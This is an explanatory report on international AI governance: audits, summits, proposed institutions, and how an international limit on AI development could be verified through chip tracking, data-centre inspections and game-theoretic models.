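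Governments avoid the most duplicated work when they recognize each other's audits. Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Governments monitor their own laboratories and review one another's monitoring. Non-members such as India and South Africa have joined the system, which the OECD estimates saves more than €300 million a year. AI auditors have no comparable set of agreed methods, so a government that accepted a foreign audit today would have little basis for trusting it.

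Suppose five countries each require their own $4 million audit of a new model. If they recognised one another's audits, the developer would pay $4 million instead of $20 million. But if each audit has a 60% chance of catching a certain flaw, independently of the others, five audits would catch it 99% of the time and a single audit only 60%. The real difference would be smaller, because auditors tend to miss the same things. The five governments could also divide up the dangers, with one testing for hacking and another for help with biological weapons. Each could then spend five times as much on its one danger without raising the total cost.

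### What existing bodies have produced

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and its experts published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with shorter updates in between. The experts summarise the evidence and leave policy to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does.

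The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does a similar job for a wider membership. The General Assembly appointed its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has since added a first thematic brief to its preliminary report. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the brief and invited experts from AI developers and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Short briefs suit a fast-moving subject better than the three-yearly assessments that some researchers once proposed for such a panel.

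Both groups have fewer earlier assessments and less scientific agreement to build on than climate scientists had. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, cites the objection that almost two decades of multilateral assessments preceded the IPCC, while AI researchers still disagree about some of the basic risks. Countries without AI developers gain the most from these reports, but no panel can assess evidence that companies haven't released.

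The testing institutes work together through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since December 2025 it has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run three joint exercises:

- In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested the same Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, as a pilot.
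- In early 2025 members tested safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found them somewhat weaker outside English.
- In mid-2025 they tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking.

A country without a leading developer can contribute to the language tests, since speakers of Kiswahili can spot a harmful answer that an English-speaking tester would miss. The first two exercises gave members practice in running tests together, but they used models whose weights were already public, so they did not test whether a member would share access to a closed model that worried it.

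The AI summits produced the most when their subject was narrow. Both the United States and China signed the 2023 Bletchley declaration on AI risks (SiliconANGLE, *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety*, 2023). In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which gave outsiders something to hold them to. The 2025 Paris summit covered much more and produced, among other things, a coalition on AI's environmental impact (Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI*, 2025). China signed that summit's main statement, but the United States and Britain declined. India hosted the fourth summit in February 2026.

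The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on an 11-point voluntary code for AI companies in 2023, according to Courthouse News. Since 2025, companies have been able to report through the OECD on how they apply the code, which is part of the Hiroshima Process. The process also has a Friends Group that includes other countries, whose priorities can differ. In *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a March 2026 speech to that group published on Regjeringen.no, the Norwegian speaker concentrated on criminals who use AI for fraud.

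Any UN member can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for worldwide controls on AI and wider access to it, according to the UN. The meeting's output is its co-chairs' summary of the discussion.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement that went further than most of these bodies had. According to the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), its signatories want:

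- companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks
- governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation
- UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds

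At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the Commission the next day, perhaps only because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

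The Finnish–Norwegian call stayed open to other leaders. Britain and France both signed the later Paris call, but this did not make them signatories of the earlier one. The French presidency's text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), only lists the Finnish–Norwegian call among the efforts that had laid the groundwork for cooperation.

The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out. They also set no thresholds, and Hindustan Times (2026) notes that governments would still have to negotiate them. They addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, although only a government can make a test mandatory. Each signatory could require tests for models sold in its own market without waiting for the UN.

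### Canada's Technology Stability Board

CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that in mid-September Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body. His model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and recommends rules. National regulators decide how to apply them, and the board can't give orders to banks. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman had proposed a similar "Geotechnology Stability Board" in 2023.

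In Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gave the board the more demanding job of evaluating models before release to make sure they were "aligned" with what they were supposed to do. The Financial Stability Board does not inspect banks, because national supervisors do that. Canada's board would therefore need its own testers or staff from national institutes. Fifty testers at $300,000 each would cost $15 million a year, excluding computing, and developers would still have to give them access to the models.

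Støre compared the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites under legal agreements that took years to negotiate, whereas G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, the model for Canada's proposal, at a summit in 2009. The board Canada proposes could start much sooner than an IAEA-style agency, but it would depend on members' goodwill. Solomon's account of the Canadian proposal also includes no thresholds for convening states, unlike Støre and Stubb's proposal.

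By 3 December the board was still a proposal. Solomon called it urgent but did not confirm that anyone would set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He spoke days after an apparent attack on Canadian government systems that affected at least 4,600 people and organisations.

### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models according to what each body would do. Existing and proposed arrangements fit these models roughly as follows.

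| Model | Example from another field | Nearest arrangement for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC | International AI Safety Report, UN panel |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | UN climate conferences | Summits, Global Dialogue, G7 code |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Parts of the institutes' network |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA | None |
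| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board | Canada's proposed board |
| International joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Canadian and German funding for safe AI research |
| Distribution of benefits or access | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Scattered national programmes |

Joint research is further along than most of the proposals. In September Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, to develop AI that is safe by design. Canada's June strategy, quoted in Newswav's *Canada PM issues warning over AI and lays out strategy*, proposes that "aligned democracies" pool research, talent, computing power and procurement. A country without a leading developer could gain more from such pooling than from another declaration, if its partners let it use what they build.

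Støre and Stubb's institution would set standards, help with verification and convene states, combining at least three of the models. A state willing to attend emergency meetings might stay out of a body that could also inspect its data centres. But combining functions can also give states a reason to join. The IAEA inspects countries but also helps them use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and an AI body could offer its members computing power or help with testing. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* likewise treats access to safe AI and protection from AI's dangers as tasks for the same international cooperation.

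### A small group or a universal body

An agreement between just the United States and China would cover nearly all the leading AI developers. Small groups also agree more easily. If each country has a 95% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, the chance that all accept it is 70% for seven countries, 29% for 24, and about 1 in 20,000 for the UN's 193. In practice, diplomats weaken a text until everyone can accept it, so a universal body usually reaches an agreement, but often a vague one.

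A universal body is better than a small group of AI powers at representing the people who bear the harm. A small group could agree on a level of risk that suits its own companies and leave other countries to deal with the attacks. Countries outside the group would have little reason to follow its standards, and some might host developers that wanted to avoid them. China could also refuse to follow rules made without it. At Bletchley, its vice minister of technology said that every country, whatever its size, has a right to use AI, and in 2025 China proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

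It is also unclear which small group of countries to choose. The G7 countries trust one another more than most countries do, but the group doesn't include China. The main developers are in the United States and China, but the two governments trust each other so little that they have only just agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

The Financial Stability Board offers a compromise. It has members from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and consults about 70 more through six regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its predecessor began in 1999 with the G7 countries and added others later. The G20 enlarged it after the 2008 crisis, which had started largely in American housing finance and hurt countries that had no seat. But consultation gives a country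 much less influence than a vote, and Kenya, which signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, might reasonably want more.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Wyckoff, 2025) favours expanding the existing network of bodies instead of building a central one, and opening standards work to poorer countries. A network can keep up with AI more easily than one large organisation, but no member has to do the jobs they would all rather avoid, such as enforcement.

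Which countries should take part probably depends on the task. Scientific assessments and incident reports are more useful with more countries, and poorer ones can take part at modest cost. Sensitive test results are safer in a smaller group. Any limit on the pace of development would have to start with the countries that host the developers, because the others can't impose it.

### Objections to international action

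The US government rejects most of this in principle. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country would oppose any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. The best argument for his position is that American developers would obey an international limit while a rival secretly ignored it. This is a serious objection to a binding limit that nobody can verify, but it has little force against shared test methods or scientific reports, because they don't restrict what anyone can build.

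American officials also work in international bodies that only make recommendations. In a July speech, Michelle Bowman of the US Federal Reserve said that the Financial Stability Board would finish a report on responsible use of AI in finance as a product of the American G20 presidency (Bowman, 2026, *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*). Refusing all cooperation would leave Americans exposed to models built elsewhere. CeSIA's *International Governance* points out that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so even strict American rules could not control those models.

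AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects for nearly the opposite reason. Its head, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that governments were losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing EU law and laws against hacking now, and to hold developers liable. He argued that prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions would soon end the irresponsible behaviour, according to cash.ch.

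The signatories have powers they haven't used, including the European Commission's power to fine developers. Prison sentences would be hard to obtain, because American hacking law generally requires someone to have broken in knowingly or intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the July attack. Existing law is also much less useful to countries such as Kenya, which can't easily punish a company in California.

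Governments can enforce their own laws while they negotiate, since regulators do one job and diplomats the other. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises calls for both full enforcement of the AI Act and support for Canada's board. Enforcement could also improve the negotiations, because officials who have inspected a developer know better which checks are practical.

After the American midterm elections, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen hopes to discuss it with the new Congress, though she expects it to take time. Congress can't make the president negotiate, but it could pay for the Commerce Department's testing centre to take part in more joint tests.

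## Verifying an international limit on AI development

Governments can share reports and test results without giving up much, but a limit on AI development requires each side to stop doing something its rival could continue in secret. Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could benefit both sides, but acknowledge that it might be unworkable if nobody can verify it. How hard verification is depends on what the limit covers.

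| Limit on | Example of a rule | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | A maximum number of AI chips for each country | How many chips there are, and where |
| Training runs | No run above an agreed number of operations | What the chips did, and whether someone split one large run into several |
| Automated AI research | No use of AI agents to design new models | What the agents were working on |
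| Deployment | No use of the most capable models outside inspected sites | Which model is running, and how capable it is |

Hardware is the easiest part of a limit to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising areas for verification, because advanced AI requires it and governments can control where the hardware goes. Research is much harder to check, because an AI agent improving a training method may use the same chips in much the same way as one repairing a bank's software.

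*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. The ban on research that hinders verification matters because, if someone developed a way to train powerful models on scattered home computers, inspectors who visit only data centres would miss that training.

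### From declaring chips to finding hidden ones

Each country would begin by declaring the type, owner and location of its AI chips, which requires no new technology. A country could make a false declaration, but inspectors can check it against the sales records of the few companies that design and make the chips. Those records are incomplete because some chips are smuggled or resold.

Inspectors would then count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that if governments let them in, inspectors could start immediately and install cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. If 2% of the declared chips are dummies, a random check of 150 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Counting fails if someone moves real chips out after the inspectors leave and the cameras miss it.

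A chip could also help prove where it is. A trusted computer sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the computer. This can show that a chip is in the wrong country, but not which building it is in. A thief who extracts the key can also reply from another device. The US government's AI Action Plan recommended location checks in July 2025, but the details were still unclear, according to TrendForce's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Launches* (2025).

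Inspecting a data centre means checking its rooms and wiring as well as its chips. A design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats guards, access controls and inspections as prerequisites, because monitoring equipment is useless if someone can run a cable around it. These methods are ready but need many people. Keeping one inspector from each side at 200 sites day and night would take about 2,000 people, assuming five for each post to cover shifts and leave. The methods would fail mainly if a connection or room went unwatched.

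Methods for confirming what the chips did are less developed. The operator would declare each job, and network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, would record evidence for checking the declaration. Inspectors could then rerun randomly chosen pieces of work on a separate computer to see whether the results match. If they rerun one piece in 1,000, an operator that hides 3,000 forbidden pieces has a 95% chance of getting caught.

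Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that network taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price. Traffic between chips inside the centre is much heavier, so tapping it is harder. Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that by summer 2026 engineers had mostly agreed on a minimum version of the whole verification system but had not yet published the details.

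Even with a perfect record of a cluster's traffic, inspectors must still decide whether a job was allowed. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when serving customers, so a forbidden training run can consist largely of work that looks permitted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic but does not cover how to make this judgement, or how to find undeclared chips, which no tap in a declared data centre can reveal.

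Limiting how fast groups of chips can exchange data could partly address disguised training. A customer's question and answer contain little data, while ordinary training sends huge updates between machines. At 10 megabytes a second, an update of one trillion bytes takes about 28 hours. But researchers are developing training methods that communicate less, so the limit would need regular review.

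A country can't prove to inspectors that the chips it has shown them are all it has, so the search for hidden sites has no clear end. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists this burden of proving a negative among the main difficulties but still concludes that AI verification may be workable.

Satellite imagery can already help verify the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats it as an independent check, since public information about data centres is often incomplete. But if a country hid 75,000 chips that drew 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would use about 105 megawatts in total, which is hard to conceal in one place. Spread across 50 buildings, they would use about 2 megawatts per building, no more than many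 factories. Inspectors would then depend on purchase records, intelligence agencies and people willing to talk.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, review ten methods, from those a country can use alone to those that need access or special hardware, and find none foolproof. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, satellite images and customs records can both miss the theft of chips from a declared data centre, while a camera inside the centre might record it.

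### Guarantees built into the chips

AI chips could do some of the verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with a second processor that can prove what the chip has done or enforce agreed rules on it. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both, and the device would disable itself if someone tried to break in.

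A rival might fear that the processor's designers had hidden a way around it. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards, for example. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design the processor together and justify each choice, or each build one. With two processors, every instruction would pass through both, and the device would lock if their results differed. They suggest duplication might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of a chip's price.

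Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they took apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. Sampling is therefore fairly good protection against a secret training run, which would need many compromised chips. It would almost certainly miss a single compromised chip, which may be all a thief needs to extract a powerful model.

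These guarantees will take longer to put in place than network taps. Commercial chips already have some security features, but manufacturers rarely design them to withstand a determined state. Chips already in use would also need replacing, modifying or registering. An agreement that started soon would have to rely on inspectors and equipment outside the chips, at least at first.

### How long an agreement can last

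Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, in which both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, and reports that he checked all its output himself.

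Suppose the follower cheats while the leader stays paused. It progresses through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. If its own research adds a each month, the gap is G, and copying closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

For example, if the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 3.4 points a month from research and 13.2% of the remaining gap from copying, it gains 16.6 points in the first month. At that pace, it would close the gap in six months. But there is less to copy as the gap narrows, so catching up takes about 12 months.

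The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. It shrinks during the pause because both countries keep installing chips. Comparing the two countries' models would not reveal this, because neither is using the chips to build better models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but the pace of research doubles only once a year because extra compute has diminishing returns. If the follower waits a year before cheating, its research adds 6.8 points a month instead of 3.4, and the formula gives a catch-up time of about eight months. Gan's fuller model, in which AI also speeds up research, gives 12 months at the start, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

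Monitoring has to deter cheating within this window. If it produces an average of m findings a month when a country is cheating, the chance of detection within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if both race. A cheater caught in time gets 1, because the other side restarts. With C for the payoff from cooperating, B for a successful breakout and R for racing, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

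m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)]/w = 0.383/w.

Each country must also prefer paying for the monitoring to racing without an agreement. If a unit of monitoring costs each country k, this requires km ≤ C − R. Monitoring strong enough to deter cheating must therefore cost no more than either country gains from cooperating:

k × 0.383/w ≤ C − R.

Gan sets k at 27, and the gain is 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the window must be at least 6.9 months long. The follower's window is shorter than that after month 18.9. Other assumptions give very different dates.

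| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and therefore more valuable. The 31.8-month figure with cheaper monitoring is a limit set by the game's design, not the point where cooperation fails. After that, the 36-month pause would end before the follower could catch up. Whenever cooperation can hold, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, as in a stag hunt.

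The dates depend heavily on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration. Nobody has measured what control of advanced AI is worth to a government or what detecting a secret programme would cost. Gan also assumes that the window for a secret advance by the leader stays at 12 months. If that window too shrinks as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4.

Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes its frozen model. If the goal is to reach the most advanced AI first, cheating doesn't get the follower there first in Gan's example. The leader's research is so much faster that it still wins after waiting the full 36 months to restart. The clock is therefore most relevant to governments that fear a rival could use a temporary lead, for instance to attack their networks.

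The leader's threat to restart must also be credible. In the main example, Gan gives a mutual race a 40% chance of catastrophe. In his separate simulation of AI development, the chance is 80%. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower at first. After about six months, safety research has reduced the danger enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4.

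At the start of the example, a cheater has a surprisingly low 32% chance of getting caught in time. This is enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but perhaps not one that overestimates its chance of success. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would cost 27 × 0.693/12 ≈ 1.56, slightly more than either country gains from the agreement. Gan's condition is therefore only a minimum for cautious governments, which would need much cheaper monitoring.

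Negotiators could also slow the decline in the follower's catch-up time by limiting new chips. In Gan's model, catch-up time would stop falling if the follower's research capacity stopped growing, though in practice better algorithms could still shorten it.

### When openness is a danger

Gan's monitoring cost covers money and staff, but not what a rival learns while inspecting. The openness that assures one side of the other's compliance can also make the inspected side less secure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is why rivals seldom limit their arms, as Gan notes. In January 1999, weeks after American and British aircraft bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

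An inspector might learn where a data centre gets its power, which would help an attacker. The inspector might also learn how a company trains its models efficiently, and a few pages of notes on that method could be worth more to a rival than a stolen chip.

Suppose that in Gan's example each country also suffers a security loss of 0.5 as soon as it admits inspectors, whether or not anyone cheats. This reduces the gain available to offset the burden of monitoring from 1.5 to 1, so the window has to be at least 10.3 months, and cooperation can hold only until just before month 6. If the loss exceeds about 0.64, cooperation can't hold even at the start. These figures are no better founded than Gan's payoffs, but they show that a security loss well below the full benefit can defeat an agreement.

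Engineers are trying to reduce this loss. In the design Cankaya describes, a separate computer would check the declared work under strict limits on how much information could leave it. Ideally, a foreign inspector would learn only whether the work matched the declaration. But if an inspector finds a discrepancy, the operator may have to reveal more to explain it, and a hostile inspector could report false discrepancies to learn secrets.

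### The nuclear precedent

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected nuclear sites for more than 60 years. Treaties prohibit all but ten states from acquiring nuclear weapons, as Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The states bound by these treaties declare all their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the sites and monitor the sites with surveillance equipment.

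The agency employs about 2,500 people, of whom fewer than 300 are inspectors. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on this work, which covers about 1,300 facilities and other locations. The 2,000 AI inspectors in the earlier example would be about seven times the agency's number of inspectors. They would stay on site, whereas most nuclear inspectors visit periodically and leave cameras and seals behind.

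The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material within a set time, not to account for every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
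| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The time limits reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into a weapon, so they resemble Gan's response window. For AI, both the quantity and the time would keep changing, because better algorithms make the same number of chips more dangerous every year, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1980.

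Under the basic agreements, inspectors mostly visit declared sites. In states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for wider agreements, they can also visit other places at short notice and take environmental samples. The agency can't punish anyone, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it worked secretly on enriching uranium, partly at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors accounted for all the declared material, but the secret work went on in other buildings at the centre. This failure was the main reason for the Additional Protocol.

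Inspectors did much better in North Korea in 1992. The country claimed to have separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the isotopes in a few swabs of dust taken by inspectors showed that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused a special inspection, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The inspectors had detected the false claim, but other governments could not agree on a response that would stop the programme.

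Plutonium carries traces of when it was separated, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has answered customers' questions. A chip's owner can also switch it between these uses within minutes. But only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors would have fewer sources to watch.

The IAEA does not police the nuclear arsenals of the major powers, whereas an AI limit would have to start with the United States and China. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent in that respect. For 13 years, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors watched one in Utah. But a missile is much easier to recognise at a factory gate than a forbidden calculation is inside a computer.

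### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for an international limit on AI development is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario describes what the group thinks should happen, not what it expects. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree on joint regulation in 2029 and then advance under a ceiling that they raise together. They pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and spend five years making it safe before they restart.

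The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then find the existing ones and move them to "whitesites", data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and have the monitoring technology ready in one to two years. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, contributed to the plan and has recommended grants for organisations working on this technology, so he is not a neutral source.

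Monitoring equipment would be cheap compared with the data centres. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a $50 billion data centre, that is $50 million to $500 million. By the same account, about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare.

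Plan A also addresses the shrinking response window that Gan describes. Each side could destroy the computing capacity the other had added since the deal, either with remote kill switches or because the new data centres stood in third countries. A cheater caught in time would lose the extra chips that had shortened the window. But a kill switch in a rival's hands is the kind of danger Coe and Vaynman describe, and a government might refuse to let a rival switch off computers its economy had come to depend on.

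The remaining 1.5% of chips is the main technical worry. A country with 5 million AI chips could hide 75,000. At the chip speed assumed earlier for the EU's threshold, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about 39 days. The AI Futures Project estimates that a hidden project would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because the open projects would have far more compute.

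That estimate depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, after six years the hidden 1.5% could do what 96% of the original stock could do at the start. Plan A therefore includes measures to slow algorithmic progress. One reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan doesn't restrict researchers from sharing discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions could make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but that he was open to them if they became politically possible.

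The largest decentralised training run, spread across many small sites, is still only about 0.1% of the size of a leading run, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This supports a focus on large data centres for now and is one reason Plan A treats the agreement as temporary. In Gan's main example, cooperation becomes impossible well within two years, but Plan A's pause lasts five. The plan's kill switches, safety research and chip controls would have to cover the remaining years.

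### The best case for verification, and against it

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a way to verify an agreement without waiting for new hardware. Under "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and the ability to read, but not change, internal messages and work logs. A large secret project would require many people to give instructions, report results and ask for computing time. Inspectors who could follow these communications wouldn't have to infer the purpose of a computing job from network traffic alone.

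This is the strongest case for feasibility, because it uses existing methods and also covers research, which is hard to check by counting chips. It works best against a company that breaks the rules without its government's help. A government that wants to cheat can move a few hundred researchers to a military site that inspectors can't enter. Inspectors might notice that the researchers were gone but wouldn't know what they were doing.

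It also requires the companies to give up nearly all their secrets. Plan A would make research ideas public, so inspectors would have less to steal. But another reader of the announcement pointed out that if the published research included a very efficient method for building superintelligence, each government could run it secretly on hidden chips.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to Alexander's description of the deal as "trustless", meaning that neither side has to trust the other, because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He adds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule but can't give it a reason to stay in the agreement. Many of the systems Plan A needs do not exist yet, according to its own assessment of verification.

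The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran supports Friedman's point about staying in an agreement. IAEA inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its main limits, yet the United States left in May 2018 after a change of president. Better inspections would not have saved the agreement. This affects how long verification is useful, not whether it works. An AI agreement that lasted only three years could still provide that much time for safety research.

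The case against an international limit looks stronger if the limit is long or comprehensive. Inspectors could probably detect a very large training run in a declared data centre if both governments gave them access. They would have much more trouble verifying a ban on automated research or finding a small hidden cluster, and those gaps become more serious as algorithms improve. A short agreement on the largest training runs would rely least on verification methods that nobody has yet tested against a hostile state.

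### What trials could show

Trials would replace some of the guesses with measurements. Two friendly governments could equip one data centre with taps and cameras, then ask a team to hide forbidden training runs among ordinary work. If the team hid 30 runs and inspectors caught them all, the governments could be 95% confident that inspectors miss fewer than about 10% of such runs. The trial should also record how many permitted jobs the inspectors wrongly flagged, how much the checks slowed the data centre, and what the inspectors learned that they were not supposed to.

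These results would supply several of the numbers in Gan's condition. The time to detection would give m for cheating inside a declared site, the bill would give part of k, and the leaked information would give some idea of the security loss. A separate exercise could test the search for hidden sites. One government would hide a few thousand chips in its territory and let its partner look for them using satellites, sales records and interviews.

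From 2007, Britain and Norway practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the country without nuclear weapons. They also built a device that measured radiation but displayed only a red or green light, so inspectors could check an object without learning its design. A similar device for AI would have to produce an equally simple result when checking a much more complicated object.

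Trial inspections between allies would test equipment and procedures, but not each other's willingness to cheat. A team that volunteers to hide a training run in such a trial has neither an intelligence agency's resources nor years to prepare. The United States and China could start with trials at one data centre each, holding older chips and no valuable models. If they couldn't agree on inspectors' access to those, they would be unlikely to agree on access to sites with newer chips and valuable models.
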